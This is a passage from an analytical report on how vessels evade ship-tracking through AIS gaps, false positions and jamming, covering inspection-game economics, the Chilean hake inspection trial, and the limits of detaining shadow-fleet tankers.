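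The results for trawlers and purse seiners point towards lawful motives. Trawlers work on continental shelves, where competition for good grounds is intense, so their crews have a reason to hide the best ones. Purse seiners' gaps were concentrated near West Africa and in the Arabian Sea, where pirates had attacked ships. But a crew that hides a good fishing ground from competitors may also be hiding an illegal catch.

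The study also includes a case in which a suspicious silence concealed a lawful transfer at sea. A fishing crew switched off the ship's transponder but left on an AIS beacon attached to the fishing gear. The beacon's track showed the ship meeting a refrigerated cargo vessel during the gap. The flag state confirmed that the two ships had transferred catch, and both were authorised to do so in that region. Other gaps preceded arrests. The Oyang 77 went dark nine times beside Argentina's waters before the coast guard caught it.

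A few such cases are not enough to estimate what share of deliberate gaps are illicit. Heather Welch, the study's lead author, said in UC Santa Cruz's *Global analysis shows where fishing vessels turn off their identification devices* that there were "some legitimate reasons" for switching off the devices and two "potentially nefarious" ones: fishing without permission and hiding unauthorised transfers. She did not estimate how common either kind was.

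### Alaska and Argentina

Four hot spots accounted for more than 40 percent of the hidden hours: 16 percent next to Argentina's waters, 13 percent in the Northwest Pacific, 8 percent off West Africa and 3 percent near Alaska.

American trawlers caused the Alaskan hot spot. US authorities can still track these boats through VMS, which crews cannot legally switch off and competitors cannot receive. Welch and colleagues therefore conclude that the crews were probably hiding good fishing grounds from one another.

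Most ships that go dark near Argentina belong to foreign fleets fishing far from home. Their own governments may still receive VMS reports, but Argentina's authorities probably can't access them. When one of these ships goes dark just outside the boundary, Argentina may have no record of whether it crossed.

The two gaps would look alike on a public map, and the flagging rule would treat them the same. They differ in whether the authority responsible for those waters has another source of data on the ship. If it does, it can check where the ship went and drop the matter.

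For the same reason, a fleet's share of hidden time is a poor guide to how often its crews break the law. The American fleet was hidden for 4.7 to 8.3 percent of its time at sea, compared with 3.0 to 5.4 percent for the Chinese fleet, although the Chinese fleet had more hidden hours in total. Fleets in which more vessels carry AIS also have more chances to switch it off, while a fleet that never used it would have no gaps.

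### What the rules allow

Under the IMO's guidelines, a master may switch off AIS if they believe leaving it on could endanger the ship's safety or security. Gard, a marine insurer, says the crew should record the date, time and place in the logbook. The procedure is routine on board. Sharma, a ship's captain, says the master gives the order, after consulting the company's security officer where necessary, and the duty officer notes the reason and, later, when the signal was restored.

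A gap alone therefore cannot prove that a ship broke the IMO's rules, because that depends on the reason for the gap. The International Union of Marine Insurance considers switching off without a legitimate reason a breach of SOLAS. It adds that an insurer may refuse to pay if a ship went dark to evade sanctions. A gap is even weaker evidence against most fishing vessels, because SOLAS does not require them to carry AIS.

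An honest crew can use the logbook to show why its ship went silent, but writing "security" is just as easy for a dishonest one. An entry is stronger evidence if it matches something the crew did not control, such as a naval warning of attacks in that place on that day.

Governments disagree about whether the rules should change. In the Maritime Safety Committee's *Revision of the Revised guidelines for the onboard operational use* (2026), the EU countries, the European Commission and several shipping bodies propose revising the AIS guidelines. After several ships linked to it were seized, Russia asked the IMO to restrict the use of tracking data to safety and navigation and to legitimise switching AIS off. Lloyd's List judged in *Stop abusing AIS data, Russia tells IMO* that the call to legitimise switching off was unlikely to win international support.

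### Jamming and the cover it gives

All these estimates assume that ships' navigation equipment is working. Jamming can drown out the signals from navigation satellites, so that the transponder broadcasts a wrong position or none.

In November 2026, jamming near the Strait of Hormuz was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day, and shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation, according to *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026). Raymaker and colleagues ran a program on worldwide AIS data that recorded suspicious tracks from 2,663 vessels in about two months. A monitor that treated every strange position near Hormuz as possible deception could flag that many cases in a few days, though many would involve the same ships.

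Such interference also occurs far from any war. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes interference that affected ships approaching the port of Long Beach on the night of 29 January 2026.

Around Hormuz, the fighting between Iran and the United States also gave crews a good reason to switch off AIS on purpose. In an advisory of 24 September, the Joint Maritime Information Center, JMIC (2026), reported three attacks on ships in the strait over a few days, one of them fatal. It told ships to keep AIS on unless security threats prevented it. It also reported that commercial tracking data showed only single-digit numbers of ships passing in each direction, while US naval data showed about 30 transits a day.

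Even if "single-digit" meant nine ships each way every day, tracking data would have missed 12 of the 30, or 40 percent. JMIC does not separate the missing ships that had gone silent for safety from those whose signals were jammed or those that were evading the US blockade.

This makes official traffic counts hard to interpret as well. UKMTO's *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026), from a British office that relays warnings to merchant ships, used AIS alone to count 18 outbound and 21 inbound transits in the first week of August. Each figure was about 4 percent of the average before the conflict. Some of that drop reflects ships staying away, but some may come from ships that sailed through without broadcasting. UKMTO also marked several of the ships that did broadcast as flying false flags. Whether a ship in the strait was broadcasting had therefore become weak evidence of whether it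 was doing anything wrong.

The rule that Welch and colleagues developed would flag none of these ships, since the whole strait lies within 50 nautical miles of land. But Global Fishing Watch still uses estimates of reception quality from 2017 to 2019 while it works on monthly updates. If jamming now interrupts ships' positions in more open water where reception used to be good, the rule may classify the gaps as deliberate. If this tripled the false-positive rate from 3.72 to about 11 percent, precision would fall from 76 to 51 percent in the fleet where 20 percent of gaps are deliberate.

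Widespread innocent gaps also give evaders an excuse. In late 2021, a new Chinese data law disrupted the supply of AIS data from China's coast. The law firm Reed Smith (2021) warned that ships carrying North Korean coal and ore through the Yellow Sea might blame the law for gaps their own crews had caused. An investigator would have had trouble disproving that excuse from AIS data alone, because many law-abiding ships had gaps in the same waters at the same time.

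False tracks are also harder to dismiss when so much of the other tracking data is unreliable. On 23 November 2026, an Iranian tanker with no previous track appeared on AIS to have sailed past the US blockade outside Hormuz. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) called the route unlikely and reported that the episode had raised new questions about how well analysts could follow ships in the area.

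## How do evaders change their behaviour when monitoring changes?

When a monitor improves, some evaders give up and others look for something it misses. Economists have a simple model of this choice, and a large field experiment in Chile tested parts of it on fish sellers, not ships. The evidence from ships is more limited, and much of it comes from companies that sell detection.

### The inspection game

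An inspection game has two players. A ship's crew decides whether to break a rule, and an authority decides whether to inspect. Breaking the rule brings the crew a gain g if nobody finds out. If an inspector finds the offence, the crew loses the gain and pays a penalty L. Inspectors sometimes miss things, so let d be the chance that inspecting an offending ship exposes the offence. If the authority inspects with probability p, the crew's expected return from offending is

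(1 − pd) × g − pd × L = g − pd(g + L)

Obeying the rule returns zero, so offending stops paying when

p = g / (d(g + L))

With g = 1, L = 9 and d = 0.5, p = 1 / (0.5 × 10) = 0.2, so the authority has to inspect one voyage in five. If crews learn to conceal their offences better and d halves to 0.25, it has to inspect two in five to have the same effect. If d drops below 0.1, p rises above 1, so even inspecting every voyage would not be enough.

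Suppose an inspection costs the authority c and catching an offender is worth b. If a share q of crews offend, an inspection is worth its cost only when q × d × b is more than c. When p is at the level above and q = c / (db), neither side can do better by changing its behaviour. With c = 1, b = 20 and d = 0.5, 10 percent of crews offend. Halving d doubles this share too, to 20 percent.

The penalty L does not appear in the formula for q, so in this model a larger fine lets the authority inspect less often but does not change the share of crews that offend. The authority can reduce that share by committing itself to inspect more than 20 percent of voyages, even when it rarely catches anyone. That commitment is hard to defend in a budget meeting, because inspections that deter offending catch few crews and so look wasted.

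### Why inspectors should be hard to predict

The calculation assumes that crews know how often inspectors come but not when. If an authority inspects on one randomly chosen day of a five-day week, the crew faces a 20 percent risk of inspection each day. If it always inspects on Friday, the number of inspections is the same, but the risk is 100 percent on Fridays and zero on the other days. A crew that knows this can break the rules four days a week and keep the full gain, and a larger fine won't deter it because it is never inspected on those days.

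However, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) show in *Slippery Fish* that an authority with very little capacity does better in the long run by concentrating inspections in one place than by spreading them evenly. Suppose the authority in the example above has to cover two ports and can inspect 30 percent of voyages at one or 15 percent at each. Fifteen percent is below the 20 percent threshold, so crews would offend at both ports, while inspecting 30 percent at one port would at least stop them there. If the authority has enough inspectors for 20 percent at each port, it should cover both.

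In his 1968 work on the economics of crime, Gary Becker described offenders as weighing gains against expected penalties. Later theorists added learning. Okat (2016) predicted that random, infrequent inspections would make people slower to find an inspector's weak points. Field experiments are rarer. Banerjee and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned police in India to fixed or rotating checkpoints for drunk drivers, and Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak compared schedules for inspecting fish markets.

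### Illegal hake in Chile

Chile bans catching and selling Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduce. The boats are hard to police because they work at night out of hundreds of scattered villages. Sernapesca, the national fisheries service, therefore turned to policing the outdoor markets where most shoppers buy their hake. Vendors rotate between these markets in fixed groups called circuits. A vendor might sell in one neighbourhood on Wednesdays and Sundays and in another on Tuesdays and Fridays.

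In September 2015, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak randomly assigned 83 of 106 circuits to inspections. Two officials searched every fish stall in a market, confiscated any illegal hake and fined the vendor $200, about two weeks' earnings. The officials visited 39 circuits on a regular schedule, such as Mondays and Wednesdays at 9 a.m., and the other 44 on days that changed from week to week. They visited 49 of the 83 circuits once a week and 34 twice a week.

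Vendors were hiding fish from the inspectors, so the inspectors' own records would have been a poor measure of success. The researchers instead sent 29 mystery shoppers, mostly women between 40 and 50, who looked like typical customers. The shoppers made about 900 visits to stalls and asked for hake even if none was on display. They did not know which markets had inspections, and the researchers never told Sernapesca which vendors had offered hake.

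Before the inspections began, about 43 percent of vendors in the comparison markets were selling hake. Sales then fell even in markets without inspectors, so the trial measured how much further they fell in inspected markets. Inspections reduced the share of stalls displaying fresh hake by 17.8 percentage points. When the researchers also counted hake that vendors had hidden or described as frozen, the reduction was 13.0 points, which could have been due to chance.

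The schedule mattered a good deal. These estimates cover hake in any form:

| | Change in share of stalls selling hake (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections on unpredictable days | −19.2 | 9.4 |
| Inspections on a regular schedule | −6.0 | 8.3 |
| One inspection a week | −16.2 | 9.0 |
| Two inspections a week | −7.0 | 9.5 |
| Information campaign only | −13.4 | 7.3 |

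If predictability made no difference, a gap as large as the one between the first two rows would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time. If frequency made no difference, a gap as large as the one between one and two inspections a week would arise 28 percent of the time. The trial is decent evidence for unpredictable schedules but only suggestive evidence against frequent inspections.

Vendors took advantage of gaps in inspections. The same vendor sold more hake in markets and on weekdays that inspectors had not visited, and was more likely to close the stall altogether in a market they had visited. Sernapesca chose which markets within a circuit to visit, partly for practical reasons, so this comparison was not randomised.

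Vendors also changed how they sold the fish. Some kept it in a cooler behind their price board, and others put it on ice and claimed to have frozen it in August, before the ban. The rules also forbade frozen hake, but inspectors seldom fined anyone for it. Many of these vendors admitted to the shoppers that the fish was fresh, and stalls without freezers were, if anything, more likely to sell "frozen" hake. By the end of the month, nearly 70 percent of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas used one of these tricks, and after a fourth inspection almost all of them did.

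The shoppers found no hidden or frozen hake in markets more than 10 kilometres from any inspections. In uninspected markets within that distance, about 4 percent of vendors were already selling hidden or frozen hake, so word about the inspectors had probably spread.

The information campaign worked differently, by reducing the gain g from selling. Sernapesca sent letters to households, handed out 80,000 flyers and put up 3,000 posters asking people to respect the ban. Sales fell by about 13 points whether or not the count included hidden fish, and vendors in places with only the campaign did not hide or freeze their hake at all. Hiding hake does not bring back customers who have decided not to buy it. In an earlier version of the paper, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2019) estimated the campaign's benefit at two thirds of that of the best inspection scheme. The government later chose to expand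 the campaign.

### Why more inspections may have worked less well

A vendor learns from each visit that inspectors come often, which is a reason not to sell, but also learns where they look. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak modelled both kinds of learning together. In their 30-period simulation, frequent inspections reduced sales faster than infrequent ones at first. They were less effective between roughly the 12th and 24th periods, because vendors had found the loopholes sooner. In the long run they were more effective again, because by then all vendors had learned the loopholes and only the risk of a visit still differed.

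The inspection game shows how this can happen. With g = 1 and L = 9, offending is worthwhile only while p × d is below 0.1. An authority that inspects with probability p = 0.2 and finds half of the offences when it does (d = 0.5) is exactly at that threshold. Suppose it doubles p to 0.4, but vendors learn enough from the extra visits to bring d down to 0.2. Then p × d falls to 0.08, and selling is worthwhile again.

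The weekly data fit this explanation. Vendors inspected once a week and those inspected twice behaved similarly at the start of September, but by the end of the month those inspected twice were selling more. However, the researchers had not specified their tests of learning in advance, and one month is too short to show whether more frequent inspections would eventually have worked better.

The trial took place in fish markets, and its result on frequency may not apply at sea. Vendors see inspectors at work, but a crew usually doesn't know when a satellite has photographed its ship, so it learns nothing from more frequent images alone. Crews learn when a coast guard acts on an image or when analysts explain how they caught someone. Global Fishing Watch, for example, has explained that a ship's reported position must be false if the satellite receiving it is out of range of that position.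 The result on predictable schedules seems more likely to hold at sea, because it requires only that crews know when nobody is looking.

### Did tankers move from silence to false positions?

The best-known account of how evaders adapt at sea concerns sanctioned oil. Windward's *The Dark Side of AIS* gives the usual version, in which crews switched off their transponders, regulators clamped down on this (the example is a 2020 US advisory), and evaders began sending false signals because a missing signal had become conspicuous.

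A tanker in sanctioned trade has a reason to broadcast a false position rather than go silent. It still needs insurance and somewhere to dock, and Raymaker and colleagues note that insurers, ports and classification societies, which certify that ships are sound, routinely treat AIS silence as a warning sign. A false position can fool a distant analyst or regulator who relies on satellite data, though not anyone in port who can see the ship.

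The advisory fits this account less well. The US Treasury's sanctions office (OFAC), the State Department and the Coast Guard jointly published *Guidance to Address Illicit Shipping and Sanctions Evasion Practices* on 14 May 2020. The agencies listed disabling and manipulating AIS under one heading and asked companies to watch for both. They described manipulation mainly as broadcasting a false name or number. Much of the guidance updated 2018 and 2019 advisories on North Korea, Iran and Syria, and all of it was voluntary.

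Even so, some of the recommendations focus more on ships that stop transmitting than on ships that broadcast false positions. The agencies suggested that insurers investigate any significant period without transmission, and that contracts forbid transferring cargo to ships that are not broadcasting. A gap in transmission is also easier to spot than an invented voyage, so even guidance that condemned both practices equally could have made it safer to broadcast false positions than to stop transmitting.

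Ships were sending false signals long before 2020. According to Riviera's *AIS tampering is on the rise*, Windward reported a 59 percent increase in GPS manipulation between mid-2013 and mid-2014. A manager at MarineTraffic, a ship-tracking service, disputed the scale of the problem and attributed most wrong positions to human error. In March 2016 the nonprofit SkyTruth described a Chinese fishing vessel that appeared to be in the Bay of Bengal but was probably in the southern hemisphere, with its reported latitude flipped from south to north. Sea Shepherd activists, who had seen earlier posts about the same fleet, sailed to a corrected position and eventually intercepted boats fishing with illegal driftnets. The New Konk gave up its own identity in October 2019, seven months before the advisory.

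Ships also continued to go silent afterwards. In *Charting the Uncharted*, Fernández-Villaverde, Li and colleagues (2025) classified the world's crude oil tankers as suspicious or ordinary for each year from 2017 to 2023, using AIS gaps near sanctioned ports, odd speeds and routes, and features such as the ship's age and flag. The suspicious group reached an early peak of 564 tankers in 2018, shrank in 2020 and stood at 565 at the end of 2023. The 2020 drop coincided with the advisory, but the researchers attribute it to the collapse in oil demand during the pandemic. The group's share of all crude tankers fell from 29.7 to 23.7 percent, largely because owners kept adding new ships.

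This is only a rough measure of silence, because a tanker can be placed in the suspicious group for other reasons. The program also splits the fleet into two new groups every year, so it will produce a suspicious group whatever the tankers do.

The location of the gaps is better evidence. After Western governments tightened sanctions on Russian oil in late 2022, suspicious gaps increased near Russian ports on the Black Sea and the Baltic. That increase would be unlikely if crews had stopped switching off their transponders in 2020. Near the Strait of Hormuz, gaps fell sharply after 2021. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues attribute this to tankers leaving the Iranian trade for the Russian one, which paid a premium. But gaps would also have fallen if some tankers had stayed and started falsifying their positions.

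It is quite plausible that some evaders in the Persian Gulf have partly moved from switching off AIS to broadcasting false positions. Lloyd's List Intelligence's *The Secret Lives of the Shadow Fleet* (2026) reports that at least 14 tankers faked port calls at Khor al Zubair in Iraq in the first half of 2025, and that nearly half of all AIS voyages to the port in that period were probably simulated. Tankers usually fake such calls to disguise Iranian cargoes. The law firm HFW's *Going dark* cites reports that over half of the petroleum gas cargoes supposedly loaded in Iraq between January 2024 and February 2025 may have come from Iran.

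Windward's own figures suggest that evaders still commonly switch off AIS. The company counted about 588,000 losses of AIS signal in the second quarter of 2024 and judged 0.7 percent of them risky because of possible sanctions evasion. That is about 4,100 in three months, compared with just over 2,500 cases of location manipulation in more than three years. The ratio means little, because different programs produced the two counts and one case of manipulation may last much longer than one loss of signal. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that evaders have stopped relying on switching off AIS.

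Many crews use both methods on the same voyage. In the summer of 2023, the New Konk broadcast a false track in the Yellow Sea for about a week before the track vanished on 3 July. Hastings and colleagues found from a satellite image that the real ship was passing oil that day to another vessel, which delivered it to the North Korean port of Nampo. The false track resumed shortly afterwards. Crews also stop falsifying their positions when they have no need to. According to SkyTruth, the tanker that US forces seized off Venezuela broadcast a false track while it was at Iran's Kharg Island terminal in July 2025. It then reported its position accurately all the way to China and back, and began falsifying it again off South America.

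Evaders may also go back to switching off AIS when the threat changes. Maritime Data's *Iranian-Flagged Dark Fleet*, a newsletter item, describes a report by the tracking company Pole Star on 29 Iranian-flagged tankers that had significant AIS gaps or had gone completely dark since 15 December 2025, shortly after US forces seized the first tanker off Venezuela. A crew that fears being boarded has less reason to care how an insurer will view a gap. However, the report covers only ships that the company already suspected, and the timing alone does not establish the motive. According to HFW, ships in Venezuelan waters instead moved their false positions further away, to Africa, Europe or Asia.

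On balance, vessels seem to use false positions more as an addition to going silent than as a replacement for it. The 2020 advisory may have encouraged false positions, but the available data are not enough to separate its effect from those of the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and the sanctions that followed.

### More spoofing or better detection?

It is also unclear how much of the reported growth in false positions is real. The number of cases analysts report depends on how many ships falsify their signals and what share of those ships analysts recognise. Suppose 500 ships falsify their signals every year. If a company recognises 20 percent of them one year and 60 percent two years later, its count rises from 100 to 300 without any change in the ships' behaviour.

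Detection has improved. SeafoodSource's *Global Fishing Watch, SkyTruth warn of vessels falsifying coordinates* reports that SkyTruth's Bjorn Bergman found the false track of a Russian-flagged tanker, the Kapitan Schemilkin, during a systematic search of AIS data for false positions. A wider search also finds false tracks unrelated to evasion. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes simulated tracks of military ships, and others that crossed Antarctica or circled in the Utah desert. Analysts had wondered for years whether false tracks came from faulty transmitters, crews or outsiders.

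Companies that sell detection benefit when the problem appears to be growing, so their counts need particular care, though this incentive does not make them wrong. Lloyd's List Intelligence recorded a "significant uptick" in 2025 and attributed it to a larger shadow fleet that had taken up the practice more widely. It also improved its detection software and reran it on 24 months of stored data. Counts from such a rerun can fairly be compared from month to month because the same software produced them all, unlike counts a company made over time with whatever software it had at each point.

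Raymaker and colleagues, who have no such product to sell, estimate that between 16 and 215 sanctioned vessels were probably falsifying their positions during the roughly two months they studied. That range is wide, and two months is too short to show a trend. Running their program on AIS data from earlier years would help reveal one, and archived radar images could show whether the ships were at their reported positions.

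False positions have probably become more common since 2022, given that many more tankers now carry sanctioned oil, but the size of the increase is unknown.

### Acting when nobody can see

Evaders can keep the same method and choose a better time to use it. The clearest evidence of this at sea comes from oil pollution. Coast Guard aircraft over the Dutch part of the North Sea use radar to look for oil that ships discharge illegally. The radar works at night, but an observer on board can't check by eye whether a spot on the water is oil, so the evidence is easier to contest in court. So after sunset, the chance of an inspection may stay the same while the chance that it leads to a conviction falls.

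Vollaard (2017), in *Temporal displacement of environmental crime*, analysed surveillance flights from 1992 to 2011 and found that illegal discharges jumped after sunset. Because sunset comes hours later in summer than in winter, he could separate evasion from any habit crews had of emptying tanks in the evening. He concluded that even a tiny chance of getting caught and a mild punishment can change behaviour a great deal. An earlier version of the paper (2015) is more restrained. It reports that the shift to night occurred only after 1999, when governments had tightened the rules. Total discharges had already fallen considerably by then, so fairly few moved to night.

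No published study seems to have shown that ships time their actions to known satellite passes, although they could easily do so. The dusk and dawn meetings in the North Korean oil trade are not good evidence of such timing, because poor light also hides ships from patrol aircraft and other ships. Darkness also doesn't always hide a ship from satellites, since a satellite image shows the New Konk's transfer at night on 3 July 2023.

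The lack of evidence that crews plan around satellite passes is not very reassuring, because satellite images cannot show what ships do between passes. Researchers could use AIS gaps to test whether crews do this. With both Sentinel-1 satellites working, about one in six 24-hour gaps should include a pass by chance. If only one in twenty suspicious gaps did, crews would probably be planning around the satellites. Researchers could also compare gaps from before and after one satellite failed in December 2021. Crews who followed the satellite schedule should have changed the timing of their gaps to suit the new one.

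### Telling deterrence from displacement

Economists call it displacement when offenders move to times, places and methods that the authority does not monitor. Alerts fall whether crews do this or stop offending. Both apparently happened in the North Sea, where discharges fell overall and some of the remaining ones shifted to night.

In Chile, an official who counted only the fresh hake on display would have concluded that inspections reduced sales by 17.8 points. Including hidden and "frozen" fish lowers the estimate to 13.0 points, which suggests that about a quarter of the apparent reduction was concealment, although both estimates are imprecise. The researchers could detect this because they used mystery shoppers to measure sales without the vendors' knowledge.

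The length of an evaluation also matters. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak cite a scheme for punishing delinquent nurses that worked at first, but health officials found ways to undermine it, and within 18 months it had no effect. Anyone who evaluated it only in the first few months would have judged it a success.

The natural way to measure evasion of oil sanctions is by how much sanctioned oil buyers receive. If fewer tankers turn off their AIS signals but buyers receive as much sanctioned crude as before, the crews have only changed their methods. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues estimate that suspicious tankers carried about 9.3 million metric tons a month between 2017 and 2023. Their estimate relies on port calls and AIS gaps, so it could miss the cargo of a tanker with a convincing false track. Buyers' customs records would depend less on the crews' behaviour, but countries that import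 sanctioned oil often withhold accurate figures.

A coast guard could also check ships that have raised no suspicion. It could choose broadcasting tankers at random, without announcing which, and buy a sharp satellite image of each reported position. If 8 of 400 tankers turned out to be somewhere else, about 2 percent of the fleet would be falsifying its position, with a likely range of about 1 to 4 percent. If the coast guard's ordinary alerts had fallen by half a year later but the random checks still gave 2 percent, crews would have learned to avoid triggering alerts. If both had fallen by half, deterrence would be the better explanation, unless offenders had switched to reporting their true positions under other ships' names.

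## What happens after a ship has been detected?

To punish an offence after a ship has been detected, an authority has to find out which ship made the bright spot on the radar image, show that its crew broke a law, establish which state may act, reach the ship, and penalise the owner or crew. If each of these five steps succeeded 60 percent of the time (an invented figure), only about 8 in 100 detected offenders would face any consequence, however many ships were detected.

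### Identifying the ship and proving an offence

Radar gives a time, a position and a rough length. To identify the ship, an analyst usually needs a sharp photograph, an AIS track from before or after the detection, or a patrol close enough to read the number on the hull.

Identifying a ship does not prove that it committed an offence, and a gap in its AIS signal seldom does. Entering another country's waters may not prove one either. Welch and colleagues point out that coastal states let foreign fleets fish in their waters under agreements that are often secret. An outside analyst who sees a foreign trawler cross the boundary may therefore not know whether it had permission.

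Two arrests near Argentina suggest that a successful case requires evidence of an offence other than going dark. The coast guard caught the Oyang 77, which had nine AIS gaps, and the Lu Rong Yuan Yu 668, which had disabled its AIS twice. The alleged offence in both cases was fishing illegally inside Argentina's waters. We know about these ships because the coast guard caught them, so we can't use them to estimate how many crews went dark just as often and got away. It is also unclear whether the gaps led the coast guard to either ship.

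A case against a vessel is much easier to make when the catch is still aboard. In 2017 authorities caught a Chinese vessel inside the Galápagos Marine Reserve with 300 tons of marine life aboard, including 6,000 dead sharks. The crew faced heavy fines and prison time, according to National Fisherman's *How satellites and AI track illegal fishing in protected oceans*.

### Which state may board the ship

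The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) gives a coastal state less power over a foreign ship the further the ship is from its shore. *Russia's Shadow Fleet under Pressure* (Kaca and Pastucha, 2026) sets out the rules for merchant ships, which the table simplifies.

| Waters | What a foreign ship may do | Main grounds for boarding |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial sea, up to 12 nautical miles | Pass through "innocently" | Illegal transfers of cargo, serious deliberate pollution |
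| Contiguous zone, 12 to 24 | Navigate freely | Breaches of customs, tax, immigration or health laws |
| Exclusive economic zone, up to 200 | Navigate freely | Pollution, damage to installations, illegal use of resources such as fish |
| High seas | Navigate freely | No nationality, a false flag, piracy, slave trading, unauthorised broadcasting |

"Unauthorised broadcasting" here means pirate radio stations, not false AIS signals. A ship with no nationality or a false flag may be boarded in any of these waters.

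These rules help fisheries officers much more than officials who enforce sanctions. Argentina can arrest a foreign trawler 150 miles off its coast because it has the right to manage the fish there. That right doesn't cover a tanker carrying sanctioned oil through the same waters, because the tanker isn't taking any resources from them. On the high seas, carrying sanctioned oil or failing to broadcast its position isn't a legal ground for boarding the tanker either.

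European governments have therefore concentrated on ships' flags. Western diplomats persuaded Panama, Barbados and Tanzania to strike more than 160 vessels from their registers, and many tankers then claimed flags they had no right to. In the first three quarters of 2025, 113 sanctioned tankers sailed under false flags and carried 13 percent of Russia's oil exports. The most common false flag was Malawi's, although Malawi has no national ship register. Kaca and Pastucha conclude that the pressure on registers exposed more ships to detention.

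### Boardings in Europe

Kaca and Pastucha list 15 cases between December 2024 and March 2026 in which a government detained, or tried to detain, a tanker linked to Russia's shadow fleet. European states were responsible for ten. According to the list, four of those ended with the ship's release, one ship escaped boarding, and one had to turn back. The other four cases were still open, and no owner had permanently lost a ship.

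Authorities identified and reached the same tanker twice in 2025, and both times it went on sailing after its release. Estonia boarded the ship, then called the Kiwala, in April because Djibouti, whose flag it was flying, said it was not on the register. During the inspection Djibouti wrote that it would accept the ship until 7 May, and Estonia let it go on 28 April. In September France detained the ship, by then called the Boracay, and released it after five days. A French court later sentenced its captain to a year in prison in his absence.

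Other cases failed for different reasons. Finland boarded the Eagle S on suspicion of damaging a power cable and four telecommunications cables, but a Finnish court ruled that it had no jurisdiction. Estonia called off its boarding of the Jaguar in May 2025, during an encounter in which a Russian fighter jet entered Estonian airspace to shield the tanker. German customs confiscated the Eventin and its 100,000 tonnes of oil after the ship broke down off the coast. In December 2025 the Federal Fiscal Court ruled that customs could not seize it, though the main case was still pending.

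A brief detention can still be expensive. The owner of the Grinch paid France a fine of several million euros, and Belgium demanded €10 million before it would release the Ethera. For comparison, a 20-year-old tanker of the common Aframax class sold for around $25 million in 2025.

Governments have reasons to detain few ships. They fear a clash with Russia, storing a tanker in port costs a lot, and under UNCLOS they cannot hold a ship for long once its owner has paid and it has passed inspection. Much of the routine checking is milder, such as asking tankers for proof of insurance. States around the Baltic and North Sea had done this more than 2,500 times by mid-2025, but nobody had verified the documents they received. Kaca and Pastucha describe these checks as more a way to gather information than a step towards detention.

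### The seizures of 2026

The United States went much further. In December 2025 its forces seized the Skipper, the tanker that had broadcast a false position off Guyana, and then blockaded sanctioned tankers sailing to or from Venezuela. MIR Online's *Seen But Not Stopped* counts at least seven seizures by the end of January 2026. US forces followed another tanker, the Aquila II, from the Caribbean to the Indian Ocean and seized it there in February.

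During the pursuit of the Bella 1, Russia added the tanker to its ship register and sent warships. US forces boarded it anyway, with British support, and detained the captain and first officer. The United States also seized another tanker, the M Sophia, but returned it to the Venezuelan authorities after about 20 days.

At least 16 tankers fled the Venezuelan coast. Four used false names and positions, and the other 12 switched off their transponders. MIR Online also credits the seizures with crippling Venezuela's oil exports and reports that exports had fallen 36 percent by December 2025. At least four of the seizures came in January, too late to have caused that fall, although the threat of seizure may have contributed to it.

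On 25 March 2026, Britain authorised its forces to board ships under UK sanctions in UK waters. They used this power before dawn on 14 June, when commandos slid down ropes from helicopters to board the tanker Smyrtos in the Channel. Reuters' *British Forces Intercept Russian Shadow Fleet Tanker* (2026) called it the first such operation led by Britain. The tanker was sailing from the Russian port of Ust-Luga under the flag of Cameroon, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Defies Sanctions* (2026), but The Week's *Indian captain of oil tanker Smyrtos charged by UK* (2026) describes it as stateless. Cameroon had been removing sanctioned ships from its register that year, which may explain the difference.

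Prosecutors charged the captain with supplying prohibited Russian oil to a third country, an offence that could bring ten years in prison. On 16 June a court ordered him held for trial (The Maritime Executive, *UK Court Holds Captain of Shadow Fleet Tanker for Trial*). The ship, however, was still at anchor off England's south coast on 3 December, with more than 113,000 metric tons of cargo aboard (Schuler, 2026, *UK-Seized Shadow Fleet Tanker Still Laden With Russian Oil*).

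In mid-November a minister told Parliament that the Smyrtos was still the only Russian shadow-fleet ship British forces had stopped since March (FleetLeaks' *UK Interdicts Only Russian Shadow Fleet Tanker, Smyrtos* (2026)). FleetLeaks' *UK Defends Seizing Russian Oil Tanker Amid Putin Threats* (2026) reports that President Putin had threatened in August to "respond in kind" to further seizures, anywhere Russia thought appropriate.

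### How many ships are there to seize?

The British defence ministry puts Russia's shadow fleet at more than 700 vessels, which carry 75 percent of the country's sanctioned oil. Other counts run from several hundred to nearly two thousand. The highest is an estimate by Windward, cited in *Flags of Deceit*, Brunila's study of how sanctioned ships change flags.

| Count | Ships | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
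| Kaca and Pastucha, April 2026 | 655 | Tankers in the Russian oil trade under EU, UK or US sanctions |
| UK Ministry of Defence | over 700 | Russia's shadow fleet |
| Brunila, from OpenSanctions data, February 2026 | 807 | Sanctioned ships that the database labels as shadow fleet |
| TankerTrackers.com, December 2025 | 1,480 | Active tankers worldwide, including those serving Iran and Venezuela |
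| Windward, 2025 | up to 1,942 | Sanctioned ships and others under suspicion |

The counts differ partly because they cover ships carrying different countries' oil. These national fleets are hard to separate, because 193 tankers carried oil for more than one sanctioned country in August 2025, up from 35 at the end of 2024. The counts also depend on the date. TankerTrackers.com's count is 1,480, compared with about 600 before 2022.

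The number of suspect ships depends partly on how much suspicion is enough to count one. A count of sanctioned ships leaves out any that governments have not yet listed, and governments disagree about which ships to list. Only 205 of the 655 tankers were sanctioned by all three of the EU, UK and US. A broader count includes "grey" ships, many of which still have recognised insurers. Windward has identified more than 1,000 of these, and many move back and forth between ordinary and suspicious business.

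The choice of estimate makes little difference when judging the seizures. Western authorities had boarded or seized at least 15 different tankers by the end of March 2026, counting both the American and European cases. That is about 1 percent of the 1,480 and about 2 percent of the 655.

However, the risk was far higher for a sanctioned tanker leaving Venezuela in January 2026 than for one passing Dover. This uneven risk fits the advice from the Chilean fish-market trial that an authority with little capacity should concentrate its inspections in one place, and it may be why so many tankers left the Venezuelan coast at once.

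### Moving to the Russian flag

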